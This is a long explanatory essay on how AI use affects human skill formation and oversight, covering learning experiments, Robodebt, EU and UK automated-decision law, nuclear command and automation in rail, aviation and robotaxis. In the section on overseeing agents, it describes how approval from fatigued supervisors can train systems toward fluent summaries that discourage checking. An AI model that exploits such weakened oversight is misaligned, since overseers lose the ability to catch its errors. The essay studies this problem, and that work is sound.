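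In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but they may still have differed in motivation. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately afterward, so the effect could have vanished by the next day.

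A logic-puzzle experiment also tried to separate using AI from thinking less. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people arrange six objects in order from five clues. For 20 minutes, some could pay a small number of points to learn the correct position of one object. This "AI" was a simulation that was always right. The researchers set the price of help at random and compared unaided performance before and after:

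| Condition | People | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 39 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 43 | 1.32 |

The order of the rows fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the gap between the top and bottom rows was not significant by the usual standard. People who had been offered easy help ended up slower, but not less accurate. Wu and colleagues found a clearer link between improvement and thinking time: people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. Thinking time was not assigned at random, so this link could again reflect the kind of person who thinks first.

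The strongest evidence comes from a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned some students to an ordinary chatbot and others to a version that gave hints. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% without detectably lowering exam scores, but it didn't improve them either. Because the assignment was random, differences in curiosity or motivation can't easily explain the results.

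Fan also cites a study of 211 students in which access to an AI assistant raised the scores they later got without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. So AI can help people learn, at least when they use it to explain ideas.

### The stock–formation gap

Fan argues that AI companies' records of millions of real conversations can't show whether these experimental effects occur in ordinary life. The records show people using skill they already have (the "stock"), but not whether anyone is building new skill ("formation"). She calls this the stock–formation gap.

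Fan defines the missing quantity as the change in what a person can do without AI:

gain in skill = unaided ability after a period of use − unaided ability before it

Suppose two trainee caseworkers each send 50 correct decision letters with the help of AI. At the start, each could have written 20 of them alone. Now one could write 40 alone, while the other could still write only 20. Only one has improved, but the company's records show the same output for both.

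A person can use old skills and form new ones in the same conversation, as when an experienced programmer learns a new library. Fan also compared usage data with the education required by 670 US occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12–13% in occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that need little preparation. Usage data therefore mostly describe skilled fields, but they don't show how experienced each user is.

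Fan argues that if AI were eroding skills across society, researchers could not detect it with existing data, but she does not claim that this is happening. She proposes linking consenting students' AI conversations to tests they take without AI, both immediately and after a delay. The tests would include unfamiliar problems. She expects the effects to be so small that detecting them would require thousands of students.

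A few platforms already have both kinds of record because they test their users. After ChatGPT appeared, students on one learning platform with 3.2 million interactions spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones, so anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were learning more.

Codeforces, a competitive programming website, is another such platform, since contest results give each user a public rating. Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for its likely traces: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. Among users who had not appeared at two elite contests, those whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly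 6% of the average gain. Among those who had appeared at the elite contests, which ban AI and supervise entrants in person, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Among recent entrants at one of these contests, those who shifted more towards the pattern tended to have higher team scores.

Yao thinks most elite entrants practise with AI, while many other users have it solve the practice problems for them. This fits the experiments, but his data don't show how anyone used AI. A programmer who simply improves would also solve more problems at the first attempt, and the shift in practice did not closely coincide with the release of AI coding tools. The elite contests also select people who did well under the ban, so their results don't show that practising with AI is safe for a typical beginner.

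### Who will train the future checkers

In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, checking gets easier as experts gain experience. They argue that automation stops people from gaining that experience. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, such as drafting letters or settling simple claims, and this is often the first work a firm automates. The firm saves on wages now but has fewer experienced people later, when there is more machine output to check. A firm has little reason to pay for training if its trainees can leave for a competitor.

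The shortage would appear late. Suppose an office has 40 experienced reviewers, loses 10% of them each year and needs five years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring trainees today, those already in training will keep the number of reviewers at 40 for five years. At the end of the sixth year it will have 36. If the manager notices then and starts hiring trainees again, the first of them will finish training at the end of the eleventh year, when only about 21 of those 36 reviewers will remain.

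Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. Fan cites studies in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. Yao recounts an older example from robotic surgery. Once an expert could control the procedure from a console, surgeons needed less help from trainees, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees developed their own methods.

People may still be able to become experts in another way. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that Yao describes, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. AI may therefore speed up learning for some juniors and replace it for others. In a call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than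 they had before it was introduced. Chess players also improved by training with computers, but the computer replaced their opponent, and they still had to find their own moves.

None of these studies followed junior staff until they became reviewers. Faster chats don't show that a worker can find the faults in an AI's answer, and a fall in junior hiring doesn't measure how much the remaining juniors learn. The claim is plausible enough for an organization to count its future reviewers now, but nobody has measured the loss the model predicts.

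### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's worry about fading skills to people who supervise AI agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good supervisor needs to pay attention, follow what the agent is doing and know the work. Someone who mostly approves an agent's steps rarely has to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or solve a problem, and so gets little practice in the judgement the job requires.

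They also describe a feedback loop that can arise without anyone intending it. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, but a tired supervisor may approve a fluent, confident summary without checking the details. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour similar summaries, which make the next supervisor even less likely to check.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but don't think these would solve the problem, because a supervisor still needs the skill and energy to use them.

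Their paper argues a position and contains no new experiment. Much of the evidence they cite concerns people who used AI to write or solve problems, or developers who reported that their attention had drifted. The paper also mixes tiredness with loss of skill. The approval fatigue seen in users of coding tools may disappear after a rest, whereas a lost skill would take longer to return. The experiments with programmers and students make the argument more credible, because people who let AI do the thinking learned less. The results from the Japanese hospital are evidence against a strong version of the argument, since doctors there used AI for three years without a measured decline in unaided detection. But those doctors still had to steer the camera and search the bowel in every examination, which is far more practice than an agent's supervisor gets.

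### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to keep supervisors capable. One is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. The trial of hints in mathematics supports this best, because students were randomly assigned a tool that left more of the thinking to them. But it did not test this exact rule, and its participants were students, not experienced reviewers. Too little help can also fail. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students who received only questions for reflection revised their work less often than those who received direct feedback. A beginner may need a hint before an independent attempt is useful. Users may also dislike the rule. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on the AI too much.

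The colonoscopy studies don't show that scheduled work without AI is enough to protect doctors' skills. The Polish and Japanese doctors both alternated between examinations with and without AI, but detection fell in Poland and held steady in Japan. Neither study varied the amount of unaided work, so a clinic can't use them to determine whether one day a week would be enough.

Rotation can mean moving people between assisted and unaided versions of the same task, in which case the same evidence applies. It can also mean moving them to a different task, which may relieve boredom and tiredness, but a claims reviewer who spends a month answering phones gets no practice at settling claims.

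Tests of unaided skill show who needs practice, though they don't preserve the skill alone. Performance with AI is a poor substitute for such a test. Wu and colleagues used people's scores from the middle of the experiment to predict how well they would do without AI at the end. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a supervisor who misses planted errors a break, a different task or retraining, but their paper doesn't test whether this restores the skill.

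A doctor's ordinary results are too noisy to show quickly whether she has lost skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor's detection rate, a clinic would need about 820 examinations before and another 820 after. The 19 Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A clinic could learn more from recorded examinations that contain known growths, because every doctor would see the same cases. Such a test would still miss a doctor who finds the growths when she knows she is being tested but has begun to hurry through her ordinary work.

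## Accountability and decisions reserved for people

Suppose a benefits office uses software that rarely makes mistakes. The office can reverse any mistakes it finds, an insurer covers the losses, and staff stay practised at doing the work themselves. A woman whose pension the software has cut may still want to know why it was cut and who decided to cut it. Accountability requires someone to explain the decision to her and answer for it, but it is less clear whether a person must also make the decision.

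### Three grounds for a human decision

One argument for reserving decisions for people is that an institution owes reasons to those it affects. Without reasons, a person can't tell whether to appeal or what evidence to bring. In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. Officials may apply a rule inconsistently, or they may consistently apply a rule that has no good reason, such as picking a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Software is good at preventing inconsistency, but it applies a senseless rule as consistently as a sensible one. The duty to give reasons requires the institution to explain its decisions, and a program that follows written rules can sometimes do this more clearly than a caseworker.

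Another reason to reserve decisions for people is that someone must be answerable for them. Others must be able to question that person, make her correct errors and penalize her if she acted badly, and a program cannot be penalized by losing its job. Barocas and colleagues add that software can hide who is responsible, because the decision seems to come from no one. But an official can answer for a system without deciding every case, as a health minister answers for hospitals.

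The last ground is that some powers are legitimate only when people use them. Sending someone to prison is the usual example. On this view, a criminal sentence expresses a community's condemnation, and only a member of the community can condemn. This is the only ground that would keep a decision from a machine even if its decisions were always correct and explained. It is also the hardest to defend, because it may harm the people it is meant to respect. Suppose that out of 10,000 innocent defendants, juries would convict 100 and a program would convict 10. Insisting on juries would then send 90 more innocent people to prison. A court could avoid these extra convictions by letting the program block a conviction but never impose one. At most 10 of the innocent defendants would then be convicted, though more guilty defendants would go free.

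Critics reply that human decisions are opaque, biased and unaccountable too. A caseworker may not know what really swayed her, and two caseworkers may decide the same claim differently. Barocas and colleagues accept this but think automated systems should be compared with bureaucracies, which make most high-stakes decisions, rather than with individual officials. Bureaucracies have files, written rules and appeals because individual officials are hard to understand and prone to error. Software that replaces the official often removes these protections. In one automated assessment for home care, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a man because he was an amputee, and the form had no place to note the amputation.

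The critics still have a point, because human procedures can fail badly. Barocas and colleagues also mention the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the evidence of faulty accounting software. Those defendants had human judges and the right to appeal. The protection such procedures offer depends on whether the people in charge can and will question the machine's output.

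### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, investigated the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of the commission's report.

The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, so that support arrived when people needed it. Employers gave the tax office only a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The program divided this total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was high enough to reduce a person's benefit, and she had declared less, the program treated her as overpaid.

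Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports A$15,600 for the year, which the program spreads over 26 fortnights at A$600 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights. She owes nothing but receives a bill for A$3,250, plus a 10% penalty. The calculation is right only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight.

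The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but it had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate.

| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the strongest signs of overpayment | The department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years |
| Investigating | An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient | A letter told the recipient to explain the mismatch online |
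| Establishing income | The officer asked employers for details if the mismatch remained | The program used the average unless the recipient supplied acceptable evidence |
| Raising a debt | A debt might follow the officer's review | The program raised it automatically |

The royal commission into robodebt found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the main automated phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). The department also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower in the benefits service alleged that officers could not check the program's results against evidence people had already provided.

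The recipient therefore had to prove the program wrong, sometimes about income from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Many people never saw the letter because it went to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. Others logged on and confirmed their yearly income, not knowing that the program would average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

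Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. The commission concluded that, on those results, 60% of the planned reviews, or about 520,000, would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Despite the pilot results, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, as many as its staff had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, the program had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

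Several institutions could have stopped the scheme. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials misled his office. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove that anyone owed money. The department corrected those cases and kept using the method on everyone else. An appeal against an automated decision does little for other people if it cannot change the rule that produced the decision.

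The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, after two court challenges and advice from its Solicitor-General. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Some recipients may have owed something, but the department had not established how much. The scheme also caused distress that refunds could not undo, and the commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving debts under it.

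Compensation has taken longer. The Federal Court approved A$475 million in additional compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which would make the average payment A$3,800. Some claimants will wait until at least mid-2028 for an individual assessment.

Holding individuals responsible was harder still. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the royal commission had referred. It found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison. It referred nobody to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions made during the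 investigation.

The Robodebt program did the division its designers intended, so it is weak evidence that machines judge badly. People chose the method, ignored warnings and defended it. But no official had to look at an individual's file and personally sign the claim that the individual owed money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* in September 2026.

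### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

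An organization might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice restricted a similar workaround in December 2023. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, because the agency would deny making the decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

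The ruling doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. A lender that follows nearly every score may be deferring too readily to the software, or the scores may be good. Tests with planted errors could help to tell which.

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through design. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

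- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organization could formally meet the requirements with reviewers who miss most errors. An amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

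Britain has moved towards allowing more automation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organizations may generally make significant decisions without a person, which the EU prohibits with some exceptions. Organizations in Britain must tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

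The United States has no general federal equivalent. A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including human oversight and a route of appeal. California's privacy regulator has gone further in defining human involvement. Under rules that businesses must follow from January 2027, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision, so a clerk who only clicks "approve" would not count.

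### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that people often can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green also found that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because agencies and suppliers can still point to the human reviewer as a safeguard.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score from a private company when sentencing. It required written warnings about the score's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. The court treated the judge's discretion as a protection, although the company kept its method secret, so the judge couldn't check how the method had weighed the defendant's answers.

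Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to security footage. The document reporting the match carried a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for arrest, but this didn't prevent the arrest. The police chief later blamed poor detective work, and the department kept the software.

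Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The agency could then proceed only after public review and democratic approval. Under such a rule, Robodebt's designers would have had to publish the pilot results and defend the 60% figure. But public review depends on honest information, and officials who misled the Ombudsman might have misled the public too.

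His claim about human ability holds for many tasks but not all, since reviewers catch far more errors in some settings than in others. The claim that oversight rules encourage bad systems is harder to establish. Agencies do cite human review when they defend an algorithm, but they might have adopted it without the rule. Nobody has compared similar agencies with and without such rules.

### The moral crumple zone

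A reviewer who can't prevent an error may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this reviewer to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest person, who had only limited control over the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instruments the operators relied on suggested too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that led to the first shutdown and had kept the reactor running, and engineers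 had designed a control room that did not show the operators what they needed to know.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In both cases the people nearest the machine did make mistakes. The operators shut off pumps they should have left running, and investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Elish's argument is about how much blame they should bear compared with the people who designed the system and set the working conditions. She draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so she identifies a pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

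If organizations apply Article 14 carelessly, reviewers could be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. An office might train a reviewer about automation bias, give her 30 seconds a case and then discipline her for missing an error. To prevent this, the office could ask after each failure whether she had the information, time and authority to stop it. If she lacked any of them, the manager who designed her job should answer for the failure. The office should also name in advance the official who approved the system, so that the last person to handle a case isn't held responsible by default.

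### The case for keeping human review

Green does not conclude that governments should simply remove people and leave the algorithms in place, and Robodebt gives a strong reason not to. The old reviews were so slow that even serious mistakes by officers could have harmed at most about 20,000 people a year. At 20,000 notices a week, the program could reach 52 times as many. Even when a human check catches few errors, it limits how fast they spread, so people have time to complain before the damage grows. This protection disappears if the office rushes its reviewers to keep up with the software.

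A human reviewer can also hear facts that the designers didn't anticipate, such as a missing foot or an employer who reported the wrong dates. This works best when the person affected can speak to someone with the power to change the result, so it may be better to use scarce staff time on people who object than on approving every case. But an office that reviews only objections will miss people who never received the letter or are too frightened to reply. For debts and other decisions that take something away, a person could confirm the evidence before the office acts, while software grants clear claims by itself.

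Oversight rules also give courts something to enforce. The SCHUFA ruling was possible because Article 22 already distinguished automated decisions from human ones. Without that distinction, the applicant would have needed another legal route to challenge the score.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The decision most strictly reserved for people is whether to use nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that people will keep control, but their declarations cover different parts of the process.

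| Declaration | What people must control |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| Joint paper by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

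In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress also made it policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public commitment by late 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. As of 2026, these remain political commitments that no treaty enforces.

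The difference between informing a decision and making it matters. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The system had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. His job was to interpret the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. The American and Chinese presidents' statement would allow software to do that job as long as a leader made the final choice, while the 2022 declarations appear to reserve it for people.

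A leader with ten minutes to respond to a machine's warning is in a similar position to the lender with SCHUFA's score. He formally makes the decision but can't examine what it is based on. Petrov is a single case, and another officer might have believed the alarm or dismissed a real one. But even a perfect warning system would not settle who should choose to kill millions of people, and the argument from legitimate power is strongest on that question.

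Other countries can't easily check that a state has kept its word. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It covered missiles, bombers and warheads, which inspectors can count, but a state can change its command software without anyone outside noticing. The declarations therefore depend mostly on leaders wanting to keep control of their weapons. Leaders could become less committed to that if they feared that a surprise attack would leave nobody alive to order a response. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible in that situation, though by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to launch it.

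## Where rail, aviation, driving and medicine draw the line

Railways, airlines, taxi companies and clinics differ widely in which tasks they keep for people. Passenger trains cross Vancouver with no staff on board, while an airliner that can land itself still carries two pilots. A robotaxi may drive through central San Francisco but not on a California freeway.

### Driverless trains on closed lines

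An international standard sorts train operation into five grades of automation.

| Grade | What the system does | What people on the train do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A driver drives by sight | Street trams |
| 1 | Brakes if the driver misses a signal | A driver does everything else | Many main lines |
| 2 | Starts the train and stops it at stations | A driver closes the doors, watches the track and takes over in an emergency | London's Victoria line |
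| 3 | Drives the train | An attendant works the doors and drives in an emergency | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | Drives the train and works the doors | Nobody needs to be on board | Metros in Vancouver and Dubai |

The French city of Lille opened a driverless metro line in 1983, decades before software could reliably recognize a person on a track. The line didn't need such software because people couldn't easily get onto the track. Doors along the platform edge opened only when a train had stopped behind them. The operator knew where every train was, so engineers could list nearly everything that might happen and plan a response to each.

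Automatic trains also have two separate systems. One accelerates the train and stops it at platforms, and the other keeps trains apart and brakes any train that goes too fast or too far. If the driving system makes a mistake, the protection system should still prevent a crash. If either system develops a fault, the train can stop. Passengers may be stuck in a tunnel for an hour, but staff have time to reach them.

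Main lines have level crossings, fallen trees, animals and trespassers, so nobody can list everything a train may meet. Faster trains also need much more distance to stop. A metro train braking at 1 m/s² from 80 km/h stops in about 250 metres. An express braking at 0.7 m/s² from 200 km/h needs about 2.2 kilometres, which is farther than a driver can usually see an obstacle, so even a driver can't prevent most collisions at that speed. Drivers are more useful at low speed, and after something has gone wrong, when someone has to inspect the train and look after the passengers.

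Some driverless trains run on open track. The mining company Rio Tinto has run them across Western Australia since 2018, on a private railway with level crossings. But the region is nearly empty, and the trains carry iron ore, not passengers. In Hamburg, automated trains began sharing tracks with ordinary traffic in 2021, with a driver still in the cab.

A closed line can also be less closed than its designers assumed. In May 2023 a construction crane fell onto the driverless metro line in Taichung, Taiwan, while a train stood at a nearby station. Staff warned the control centre, but applying the brakes remotely took about 20 seconds, and the train set off and hit the crane. A driver watching the track ahead would probably have kept the train in the station.

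People have also caused serious accidents after taking over from automation. When the control computers failed on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a driver called in to move one train drove it the wrong way and hit another, injuring 213 people. The protection system didn't brake the train because the failed computers were no longer tracking it.

National safety authorities approve driverless lines mainly on engineering evidence, such as how often each component fails and what happens when it does. Verifiability best explains their decisions, because an authority can examine a closed line and its protection system before passengers use it, but can't examine everything that might get onto a main line.

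### Two pilots in the cockpit

On a typical airline flight, a pilot takes off by hand, switches on the autopilot within a few minutes and switches it off shortly before landing. Autopilots can also land the plane, but airlines use automatic landing mainly in fog. The pilots decide whether to abandon a take-off or divert around a storm, talk to air traffic controllers, watch the instruments and deal with failures.

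US rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. In the 1950s a long-distance airliner might also carry a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. New equipment replaced the navigator and the radio operator first. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that airliners designed for two pilots didn't need a third crew member for safety, and airlines gradually stopped carrying flight engineers.

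The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether the number of pilots could fall again. Under one proposal, a single pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested; under another, only one pilot would be on board. ECA, an association of European pilots, says the first proposal aims to stretch the limits on working time by giving pilots longer rests in flight. Airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot on the longest flights, so the savings could be large.

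EASA required either arrangement to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. In June 2025 its project reported that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate this with current cockpits, according to AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the unresolved risks included a pilot falling ill, growing tired or drowsy, or making a mistake with nobody else there to notice it. These risks remained even if two pilots handled take-off and landing.

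EASA has paused its work on rules for single-pilot flying but hasn't rejected the idea for good. It first wants cockpits that can manage a pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Its finding doesn't prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous, because EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot, and they didn't meet it.

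Illness is one reason the second pilot is hard to replace. Suppose a pilot collapses once in a million flying hours, and airlines make 40 million two-hour flights a year. With one pilot on each flight, about 80 flights a year would be left with nobody able to fly the plane. With two pilots whose illnesses were independent, both would collapse on the same flight about once in 6,000 years. In practice, fumes or a bad meal could affect both, which is why some airlines serve their pilots different food. Since 2020, some small aircraft have had a system that lands the plane if the pilot collapses. An equivalent for airliners would remove much of the need for a second pilot in case of illness, but it wouldn't replace the second pilot's check on the first one's decisions.

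A second pilot protects passengers only while both pilots are in the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. Leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit throughout the cruise would create the same opportunity on every flight.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected. The flight control system also dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings lose most of their lift.

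The aircraft was flying level and would have kept flying if the co-pilots had held its angle and engine power roughly steady. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, and he didn't identify the problem either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

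The warning was confusing. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated it as invalid and silenced the warning. If the pilot then lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose enough for the warning to start again. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

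Bainbridge had described this kind of failed takeover 26 years earlier. The accident is also evidence against relying on the number of pilots alone. There were three by the end, but they had the same instruments and similar gaps in their training, so the second and third added little independent judgement. Similarly, the speed sensors failed together because the same ice blocked them all.

Regulators responded mostly with training and advice. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and EASA issued similar guidance. Since 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Pilots must also make three take-offs and landings every 90 days to stay current, but neither regulator sets a minimum amount of hand-flying during cruise. In 2016 the US transport department's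 inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

Retained human understanding explains aviation's limit on automation better than the other criteria do, because someone on board has to be able to take over from the autopilot. The weak rules on pilot practice don't fit this reasoning well, because an airline that keeps two pilots for emergencies has reason to make sure they can handle them.

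### Waymo's average and its freeway record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The software can request help from remote staff when a scene is confusing, but it still does the driving. In most other cars with driving automation, a person behind the wheel has to watch the road all the time.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

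The company counts its own crashes using reports that US law requires it to file. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage figures from the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. It also adds an estimate for the 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

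Without this last step, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink but still be 74%. Crashes in which an airbag went off, for which Waymo makes no such addition, also fell by 82%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis, covered 56.7 million miles.

The comparison has other limits. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare death rates. There is a little over one US road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's distance.

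An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. It covered 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The improvement ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, a method that their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as fleets grow.

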